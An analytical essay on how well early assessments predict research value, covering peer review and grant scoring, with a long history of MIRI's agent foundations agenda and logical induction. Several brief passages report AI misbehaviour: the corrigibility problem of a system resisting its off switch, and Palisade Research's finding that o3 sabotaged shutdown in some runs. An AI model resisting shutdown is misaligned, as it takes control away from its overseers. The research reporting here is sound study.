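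The coefficient measures delayed recognition without arbitrary thresholds, but counting Sleeping Beauties still requires an arbitrary cut-off. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) makes this point, though it treats the freedom to choose a cut-off as a strength. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which uses a threshold definition, puts the chance that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years becomes a Sleeping Beauty at about one in a thousand. Neither a count based on the coefficient nor this estimate tells us what share of *important* papers had a slow start, and neither can include important papers that everyone is still ignoring.

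The papers with the highest scores are mostly in physics and chemistry. Citations of William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 paper on making graphitic oxide took off in about 2007, a few years after physicists had learned to isolate graphene. Late recognition often came after another discipline had found a use for the work. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small social group became popular after network scientists started using his data to test their algorithms, and it's hard to blame sociologists in 1977 for not foreseeing that.

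Citation counts can also understate the recognition a paper received. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete ranks fourteenth on the list, with an awakening in 1994. Although it had few citations relative to its later fame, it was never obscure. Niels Bohr published a reply within months, and physicists and philosophers argued about the paper for decades.

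### Mendel

The most famous case of delayed recognition is that of Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno). In 1865 he told the town's natural history society about his years of crossing pea plants. When he crossed plants with round seeds and plants with wrinkled ones, all the resulting seeds were round. When the plants grown from those seeds fertilised themselves, about a quarter of their seeds were wrinkled. Mendel explained this pattern by supposing that the reproductive cells carry separate elements for each form. The society published his paper in 1866, and he died in 1884 without much scientific reputation. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results and cited him, and biologists came to regard him as the founder of genetics.

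Historians have questioned whether Mendel's contemporaries overlooked an obvious discovery. Robert Olby argued in "Mendel No Mendelian?" (1979) that Mendel was working on an older question, whether hybrids could give rise to new species, and that later geneticists read their own ideas into his paper. Augustine Brannigan argued the same year that Mendel's contemporaries had treated the work as an ordinary contribution to research on hybrids. In his view, it came to be seen as a great neglected discovery partly because de Vries and Correns were competing for priority, and crediting Mendel, who had died, helped settle their dispute. Some botanists did know the paper, and Wilhelm Focke's 1881 survey of plant hybrids refers to Mendel repeatedly.

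Mendel himself also produced some of the evidence against his rule. He crossed hawkweeds, which his correspondent Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist in Munich, was studying, and the hybrids bred true instead of splitting into the expected ratios. Botanists learned only much later that hawkweeds usually make seeds without fertilisation. An assessor in 1870 would have seen a rule that worked in peas and failed in hawkweeds, and might reasonably have concluded that it applied only to peas.

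Even with these doubts, recognition was delayed, since Mendel's ratios were in print for over three decades before anyone built on them. But the doubts make the case look more like Prout's than like a simple failure to recognise important work. Kuhn's warning about textbooks also applies, because biologists decided what Mendel had discovered after they had a science of genetics to fit it into.

### Editors and referees

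Journal editors routinely make early judgements of research, but outsiders seldom see what they reject. For *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) got access to 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three elite medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published only 62 of them. Other journals eventually published most of the rest, so citations to the accepted and rejected papers could be compared.

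On the whole, the editors and reviewers did a decent job, as manuscripts with better reviews later received more citations. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, and editors had rejected 12 of the 15 most cited without sending them to reviewers.

The journals accepted so few papers that their rejection of all of the top 14 is weak evidence that the editors were hostile to outstanding work. If they had chosen their 62 acceptances at random from the roughly 800 manuscripts that were eventually published, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time, since (1 − 62/800)¹⁴ ≈ 0.32. But the result gives no sign that the editors could recognise outstanding work. Some rejections may also have been sensible. Fiona Godlee, then editor-in-chief of the *BMJ*, pointed out that an excellent biotechnology paper may fall outside a clinical journal's focus.

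Ecology journals did better in Paine and Fox (2018), *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*. They asked researchers with papers in 146 journals which journal they had first submitted their work to, and received 10,580 usable answers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers later gained more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. Rejection may itself have lowered some papers' citations, because researchers tend to cite articles in prominent journals more. Paine and Fox warn about this effect, and also that reviewers' comments may improve a rejected paper and so raise its citations. Only 24% of the researchers replied, and those who did seem to have under-reported rejections.

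The two studies are compatible. Editors can be right about nearly all the papers they reject and still reject the few that turn out to matter most, because those few are a tiny share of the total.

### Do grant scores predict results?

Grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, which is harder than an editor's task and closer to that of a funder of alignment research. In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested how well reviewers predict success, using 137,215 project grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, with 0 the best, and the agency generally funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

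Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' past publications, past grants, career stage and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, about 10 points, was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer papers among the most cited 1% of their year. The panels' scores therefore contained information that was not in the applicants' CVs. In the Science News article *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, Lars Lefgren, an economist at Brigham Young University, said the result suggests that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

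A year later Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in output. They also split the grants into a more cited half and a less cited half. Given one random grant from each half, the score identifies the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 produced no citations.

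The two teams' figures are compatible, and they mostly disagree about what to conclude from them. The average grant in Li and Agha's data had 291 citations, so the 15% difference associated with one standard deviation in reviewers' scores is about 43 citations. The standard deviation in citations between grants was 574, so that difference is only 0.075 of a standard deviation. Squaring this gives a rough estimate that scores account for 0.6% of the variation in citations. Better scores do go with better results on average, which was Li and Agha's question, but they are almost no help in picking the better of two fundable grants, which was the question Fang and colleagues asked.

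Dropping the weaker grants also made the scores look less useful, because the remaining grants differed less from one another. But Fang and colleagues suspected that part of the correlation was an artefact, since recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. This problem affects Li and Agha less, because they compared grants from the same year.

The teams agree that the very best review scores have some predictive value. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. Li and Agha predicted that a grant scored near 0 would produce about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than one scored near 10, enough to double the average number of such papers per grant.

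A funder who makes thousands of awards should want even a small average advantage, but it gives very little help to a foundation choosing between two good proposals. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let a lottery decide among them. This is reasonable if reviewing is expensive, although it would give up the reviewers' apparent ability to spot the exceptional applications. Neither team could find out what the unfunded applications would have produced, so nobody can tell from these data how much good work the NIH turned down.

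### Novel work

There is particular reason to worry that scientists overlook unusual ideas. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan followed 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 for fourteen years in *Bias against novelty in science* (2016; full paper in *Research Policy*, 2017). They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals were far apart in subject. Only 11% of papers had any new combination. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

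Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable non-novel papers of ending up among the most cited 1% in their field. They were less likely to be in that group during their first three years, and became more likely only from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show any advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) was 18% lower, and their high citation counts came mostly from papers in other fields.

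Assessors usually count citations after two or three years, and will therefore tend to underrate the papers most likely to become important. If 1% of ordinary papers become big hits, 40% higher odds means about 1.4% for highly novel papers, so most highly novel papers still don't become hits. An unusual mix of references is also an imperfect sign of a new idea, because someone can completely rethink a subject while citing the same journals as everyone else.

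The way funding panels combine scores may add to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies usually average reviewers' ratings, and that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. A proposal rated 10, 9 and 3 averages 7.3 and loses to one that all three reviewers rate 8. An agency looking for a few big successes might prefer the first, but the average doesn't show whether reviewers were divided or all mildly unimpressed.

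### Machine learning conferences

Many alignment researchers publish at machine learning conferences, which makes the evidence from these especially relevant. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who were running NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, sent about 10% of the submissions to two independent committees. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to see what had become of the papers. The organisers of the 2021 conference meanwhile repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

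| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had chosen at random, the chance that exactly one accepted a given paper would have been 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The committees disagreed less often than that, mainly because they agreed about which papers to reject. But a paper accepted by one committee had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

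The two committees also disagreed about which papers were best. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and had only 3 in common, when random choice would have produced about one. Even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues think that part of the noise in reviewing is unavoidable, and they found no sign that it had increased as the conference grew.

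They also asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers why the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. *The Review Lottery* (2026) describes a method that may let conferences estimate how often committees would disagree without reviewing papers twice. It simulates two committees using public review records from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement rate is close to the 2021 rate.

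Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure where the noise comes from. They treated each 2014 score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general generosity (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). After they corrected for generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variance, 1.27 out of 2.55.

They then compared the scores with citations seven years on. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Scores vary less among accepted papers, which by itself weakens a correlation, but the reviewers still seem to have been better at recognising poor papers than at ranking good ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers also separately rated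 each paper's potential impact, and these ratings correlated with citations at 0.16. The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own judgement, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence speculate that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, and that clear papers get more citations.

NeurIPS reviewers mostly agree on what a proof is, which benchmarks count and what a fair comparison looks like, because they share a good deal of training, yet they still split on about a quarter of the papers. Reviewers of alignment research may also disagree about whether a paper's question is worth answering, so their judgements are probably less reliable than those of NeurIPS reviewers. This could be hard to see in a small field, where two reviewers from the same school may agree on nearly everything. Cortes and Lawrence warn that agreement doesn't make decisions correct, since committees could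 agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers have the most references. The forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post, avoids some of the noise in early judgements by holding its community reviews a year or more after publication.

### Predicting what is true

Almost all of this evidence uses citations to decide who was right, but citations measure attention rather than correctness. In "Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones" (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate. Papers whose findings failed to replicate were cited more than those whose findings held up, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of a failed finding acknowledged the failure. A reviewer who had doubted these papers would therefore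 count as wrong in a citation study.

Researchers can sometimes predict which results will replicate. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and let other researchers bet on the outcomes beforehand. The bets implied that about 63% would replicate, and 13 of the 21, or 62%, did. Betting prices were also generally higher for the studies that replicated. The bettors could often tell solid findings from fragile ones before the experiments were repeated, even though the journals had published both.

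Language models can now make some of these predictions too. In "Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results", Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2025) showed models and human experts two versions of a recent neuroscience abstract, one with an altered result. On average, the models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a narrower skill than foresight. The abstract describes the background and method of a finished study, so someone else has already decided that the question was worth asking.

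Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the alignment researcher's in "Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models". They took pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. On the questions about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on past results and given a literature search tool was right 64.4% of the time. It reached 77% across all subjects, and about 64% on unpublished ideas. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

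Models can also predict how much attention a paper will get. In "From Words to Worth", Penghai Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained one to rank new papers by likely citation impact from the title and abstract alone. A funder who relied on such a model would face the same problems as with citations, and might make them worse, because a model trained on past citations has no obvious way to recognise work that researchers overlooked.

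Experts did poorly in Wen and colleagues' test, which is a bad sign for anyone who judges alignment research by instinct. However, the pairs came from published papers, and the ideas in each pair were probably closer in quality than the options in most funding decisions. The test was possible only because researchers had already run both ideas on the same benchmarks and accepted the scores. Nobody could set the same test for Nanda's and Gao's programmes, because there is no agreed way to tell which has done more to make a very capable system safe.

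## What became of the early mathematical agenda for AI alignment?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent much of the 2010s trying to put AI alignment on a mathematical footing. In 2016 a foundation asked academics and its own advisers to review MIRI's papers, and MIRI forecast what the reviewers would say. The forecasts and many of the reviews are public, so there is an unusually good record of how people judged this work at the time.

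MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later concluded that he was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such systems safe. It spent most of the next decade writing about the problem and building a community of people interested in it. In 2013 it took its present name and moved to technical research.

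### Four problems from 2014

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented a research agenda with six supporting papers, each on one problem. MIRI later renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, argued that testing would never be enough to show that a smarter-than-human system was safe. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm, given the task of making an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A very capable system could find much stranger solutions once it left the test environment. Its designers would therefore need to know exactly what problem they had built it to solve and why they could expect it to succeed.

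Soares and Fallenstein took the theory of computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by working through every possible sequence of moves and reasoning back from the end. No computer is fast enough to do that, but the idea gave programmers an ideal for their practical shortcuts to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of ideal intelligence, and thought the theory should come first where mistakes could kill people.

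One of the problems was logical uncertainty. A reasoner with limited time often has to guess the result of a calculation it hasn't finished, but standard probability theory doesn't allow for such guesses. It gives probability 1 to any statement that follows from the axioms and 0 to any that contradicts them, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to know every theorem.

Another problem was how an AI system could trust its successor. A system might hand over to an improved version of itself only after proving that whatever the new version proves is true. Results by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove this about a system that uses the same logic. It can prove this about a system with a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic has to be weaker than the last.

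The agenda's problem in decision theory was how a program should reason about what would happen if it took an action that it will not take. For example, a program might play a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The copies always choose alike, so the program can only get 3 or 1. But defecting seems to score higher whatever the copy does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both programs defect and get 1. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that gets this case right and also covers an opponent that is only nearly a copy.

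The last of the four was corrigibility, which means accepting correction. A system that wants to finish a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose it values finishing at 10 and being off at 0. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed giving the system a compensating reward, here 10, whenever someone presses the switch, so that it gains nothing by resisting. MIRI's researchers found that the system would also have no reason to maintain the switch or repair it if it broke.

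Some readers doubted the approach from the start. One commenter on LessWrong was sceptical that anyone could develop a useful theory of AI safety before advanced AI existed, and thought that safety and capability would have to develop together.

### The 2016 review

By 2016 MIRI had enough results for outsiders to assess, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding whether to fund it. The funder's staff found the work hard to judge because it often belonged to no academic subfield and few people had the relevant background. They asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, and preferred work by newer staff because they wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

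Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the four results that MIRI had written up. So did four of the funder's technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the two groups answered different questions. The funder asked the academics how new the results were, whether the reasoning held up, how long someone else would need to get similar results, and how much the results added to the theory of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. It asked the advisers whether each paper dealt with a real obstacle to safe AI, how far it removed the obstacle, and how promising it was compared with other approaches.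 The division was sensible because a logician can judge a proof without a view on the future of AI.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the probabilities he had sent the funder before the reviews began. He had estimated how likely the academics were to find each paper good, middling or bad. The four papers were:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", which used proof-checking software to implement a partial solution to the problem of trusting a successor.
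- "Inductive Coherence", on giving probabilities to mathematical claims in a way that respects the logical relations between them.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", on learning from patterns when the right answers may arrive very late.
- "Optimal Predictors", Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished draft on how to define the best possible guess at the answer to a hard computation.

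| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could have started on it immediately |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | One academic did not find it particularly interesting, and the other was not extremely impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
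| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares was right that most of the academics would be unimpressed. But he had given the one clearly favourable verdict only a 10% chance, and had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. The reviewer who found the gaps thought the validity of the result "cannot be established" from the proofs given, although they could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

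The strongest objections concerned usefulness. One academic pointed out that the method in "Inductive Coherence" takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. A user would also have no way to tell how close the current probability was to the final one. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning were not computable at all, so he saw a doubly exponential method as progress mainly because it was computable.

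An adviser who reviewed the same paper wanted guarantees about how a system behaves after a limited amount of computation, and expected researchers to make more progress by studying real machine learning systems. The adviser's example was a recent fix for systematic overoptimism in a popular learning algorithm. The adviser also listed ways the work might still matter. The first was that they had misjudged it, which they thought "very possible".

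Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. Its staff compared the output they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers broadly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning.

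The funder gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, though it could see a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It doubted its assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, was usually the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and to compensate its staff for the time they spent on the review. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date and planned to double its research team again.

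One sympathetic reader thought the comparison with a student was unfair. This reader would have been ecstatic if a bright student, told to work on AI safety and then left alone, had come back with MIRI's results, and suspected that the reviewers had counted theorems when they should have looked at the theory MIRI was building. One reviewer replied that they cared a lot about theory-building too.

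MIRI had also warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their unimpressed response was only weak evidence against progress. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 90% of the time when there has been no progress and 75% of the time when there has. Someone who began with a 50% probability of progress should then lower it only to 0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.45), or about 45%. But if reviewers would be unimpressed either way, MIRI also could not easily show a funder that the work was going well.

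Yudkowsky had gone further before the reviews, in an email that Soares published. He expected the ideas eventually used in a safe AI to be so simple that any reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a problem. He counted Armstrong's failed switch proposal as a good deal of progress, because people who knew about it would understand why the problem was hard. His view may be true of young fields, but it left outsiders with almost no way to recognise success, since they could not treat either a difficult result or an easy one as a sign of it.

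Soares thought he and the advisers disagreed mostly about two things. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning very capable systems whose reasoning nobody understood in a principled way. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of powerful AI people built first, a change he compared to the move from hand-written expert systems to deep learning.

### Logical induction

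The fifth result in the review was still unpublished, and only two of the reviewers, Christiano and Dewey, had seen it. MIRI released it as *Logical Induction* in September 2016, the same month it announced the grant. Soares had said that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was very compelling alone. He was interested in how the simple ways of achieving their two aims, respecting logic and learning from patterns, interfered with each other. Logical induction achieved both aims.

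"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the price on day *n* is 50 cents, the reasoner gives the claim a probability of 50% that day and will buy or sell at that price. A theorem prover publishes new proofs every day, which settle some of the bets.

The traders are computer programs that read the prices and decide what to buy and sell. Each must finish its calculations on day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while keeping its possible losses within a fixed limit. Those losses must stay within the limit however the unsettled claims could turn out, given the proofs published so far.

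This rules out bad beliefs. Suppose, for example, that a claim trades at 50 cents and its negation at 40 cents. One of the two must be true, so a trader who buys both for 90 cents is sure to get back $1. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could make unlimited profits without risk. In the long run, the two prices must therefore add up to $1.

The method also handles questions that nobody has time to answer. Nobody has computed the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰, but a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about 1/10. One academic reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" used this example to explain what such a theory should achieve. Suppose that on day *n* a logical inductor's market opens trade in the claim that the digit of pi at position 10ⁿ is a 7. The known ways of computing that digit take a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, so after the early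 days no trader can find the answer in time. The theorem prover will publish it only much later.

Assume also that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no quick rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out days when 7s are more or less common. Nobody has proved this, but it seems very likely. Suppose the price of each new claim stays at 15 cents, and a trader sells one share for every $5 it has. Nine times in ten the digit is not a 7, and the trader's money grows by 3%. One time in ten the digit is a 7, and the trader pays out $1 a share and loses 17% of its money. Ten typical bets multiply its money by 1.03⁹ × 0.83 ≈ 1.083, so the money doubles about every 87 bets.

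The trader may have to wait a very long time for one bet to settle before making the next, but the criterion sets no deadline. The trader never risks more than it started with, and its profits have no limit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, another trader could profit by buying. Some trader could make unlimited profits if prices stayed any fixed margin away from 10 cents, or kept returning to such a gap. In a logical inductor, the price of each day's new claim must therefore tend to 10 cents. The price of any one claim later goes to $1 or to nothing, after the theorem prover has published the digit.

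MIRI's researchers also proved that an algorithm can run such a market. If a trader would buy a share at 10 cents and sell it at 30 cents, and its demand changes smoothly in between, then at some intermediate price it would do neither, and the algorithm sets that price. To deal with all possible traders, the algorithm combines them into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and finds prices from which the supertrader cannot profit.

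*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes other properties that follow from the criterion. Logical inductors come to believe provable claims before the theorem prover has proved them. They also strongly trust their own reasoning, which is relevant to the problem of trusting a successor.

However, the objections to "Inductive Coherence" largely apply to logical induction too. The criterion limits long-run behaviour but allows almost anything before that. A logical inductor could price every claim about pi mentioned above at 90 cents for the first billion days. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

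In a 2016 online discussion, a critic who had long been disappointed by MIRI's lack of tangible accomplishments said his doubts would be answered if logical induction took off, as he gathered MIRI hoped it would. Until then, he would remain sceptical of MIRI's value.

### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support for MIRI sooner than planned, with $3.75 million over three years. This was two and a half times the earlier annual rate, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

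The funder made the large grant to MIRI mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. The funder had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

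Its advisers' arguments still left the funder sceptical of the agenda's value, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The funder was judging whether the agenda was worth pursuing, not whether to accept it.

One review is weak evidence for it, because the scores at NeurIPS depended so much on personal opinion. But a funder looking for a rare big success has some reason to give one expert's enthusiasm more weight than the average opinion, since averaging tends to eliminate unusual ideas.

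In 2017, Dewey explained why he still had doubts about the agenda. Few AI researchers advocated it, for example, and he thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason as people do.

### MIRI changes direction

MIRI had meanwhile begun to move its main effort elsewhere. It shelved its 2016 machine learning agenda, which had been one source of Open Philanthropy's hopes, after the researchers leading it left in 2017. It then started a new engineering-heavy programme, which it announced in November 2018. The announcement described the work only in outline, as a search for foundations for building powerful AI systems that people could understand, as an alternative to opaque deep learning networks.

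MIRI also said that it would keep its new results private by default, partly because it feared that insights useful for alignment might help others build dangerous systems sooner. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, said in an online question-and-answer session in 2019 that he mostly worked on some of this "nondisclosed-by-default technical research".

Whatever its merits, this policy stopped outsiders from judging the research. People who compiled annual literature reviews for donors could not assess papers they could not read. The grants grew nonetheless. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 the funder gave about $7.7 million more, also over two years. It can be reasonable to fund unseen work by people one trusts, but the size of these later grants is weak evidence of how well the research was going.

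In December 2020 Soares reported that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. It supported some research on a smaller scale, including agent foundations, and published its leaders' increasingly pessimistic views.

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, a shift that had begun in 2023. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed before such systems arrived. Recent language models had impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected.

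One MIRI staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theory for regulators to use.

### Did the research fail, or run out of time?

Soares's 2020 statement was about the engineering programme that had replaced the mathematical agenda as MIRI's main focus, though it can be misread as a verdict on the agenda itself. The programme's failure is hard to learn from because the work was secret. Outsiders know that its leaders lost hope, but not what they tried or whether another group might have done better.

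Some ideas within agent foundations, such as Armstrong's original switch proposal, did fail on their merits. When an adviser suggested in 2016 that a system could avoid Gödel's obstacle by improving itself one module at a time, Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. These are ordinary research failures, and others can check the reasoning behind them.

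MIRI abandoned agent foundations as a whole mainly for lack of time, not because anyone had shown that a theory of ideal reasoning was impossible or useless. In late 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers about when they expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything people can. The median answer was nine years. In mid-2024 MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways.

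The two explanations are hard to separate completely. If a theory needs thirty years and has only ten, it makes little practical difference whether we say that the theory was too slow or that AI came too soon. Bourgon said that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress relative to what was needed, which is a judgement about the research as well as the schedule.

The history also bears on one of the two disagreements Soares identified in 2016. Basic research has not changed the kind of AI that people build. The leading systems in 2026 all come from deep learning, as the advisers' forecast assumed, although that forecast runs to 2036. The two sides still disagree about his other point, that aligning such systems would be very hard without understanding their reasoning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky argue that this difficulty is a reason to stop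 building them.

### The work in 2025 and 2026

Research on agent foundations has continued on a small scale outside MIRI. Kosoy, whose "Optimal Predictors" divided the reviewers in 2016, went on to develop a mathematical theory of learning and agency and still leads research on it. The Dovetail group also works on agent foundations. Researchers in the area met at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2025.

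Logical induction has not been adopted in the way the critic of 2016 had asked for, since machine learning researchers make little use of it, but it has influenced some theorists. In "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended its approach from beliefs to decisions. Their agents repeatedly face choices, such as bets on digits of pi, and learn to follow whichever efficiently computable strategies keep earning the rewards claimed for them. This is real academic progress on a question from the 2014 agenda, but it doesn't show how to make a language model safe.

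Corrigibility has the clearest connection with current systems. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model problems to solve, told it that the computer would shut down partway through, and instructed it to allow this. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions stopped this kind of behaviour, so it may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority. MIRI's researchers deserve credit for describing the problem more than a decade before anyone could run such a test. But the people testing and training these models use instructions and examples rather than the formal proposals of 2014.

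Early contributors disagree about how much the work matters now. In 2020, Andrew Critch, who helped develop logical induction, rated agent foundations as much more useful for educating researchers than for directly preventing a catastrophe. In 2026, Richard Ngo defended the tradition as the part of alignment research that still aims at scientific understanding. Another early contributor, who found the main idea behind a well-known result on cooperation between programs, replied that the tradition has little connection with the AI systems people are building today. This contributor still works on agent foundations as an enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy, and lets others decide whether it deserves funding.

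## What became of the plans to supervise AI with amplification and debate?

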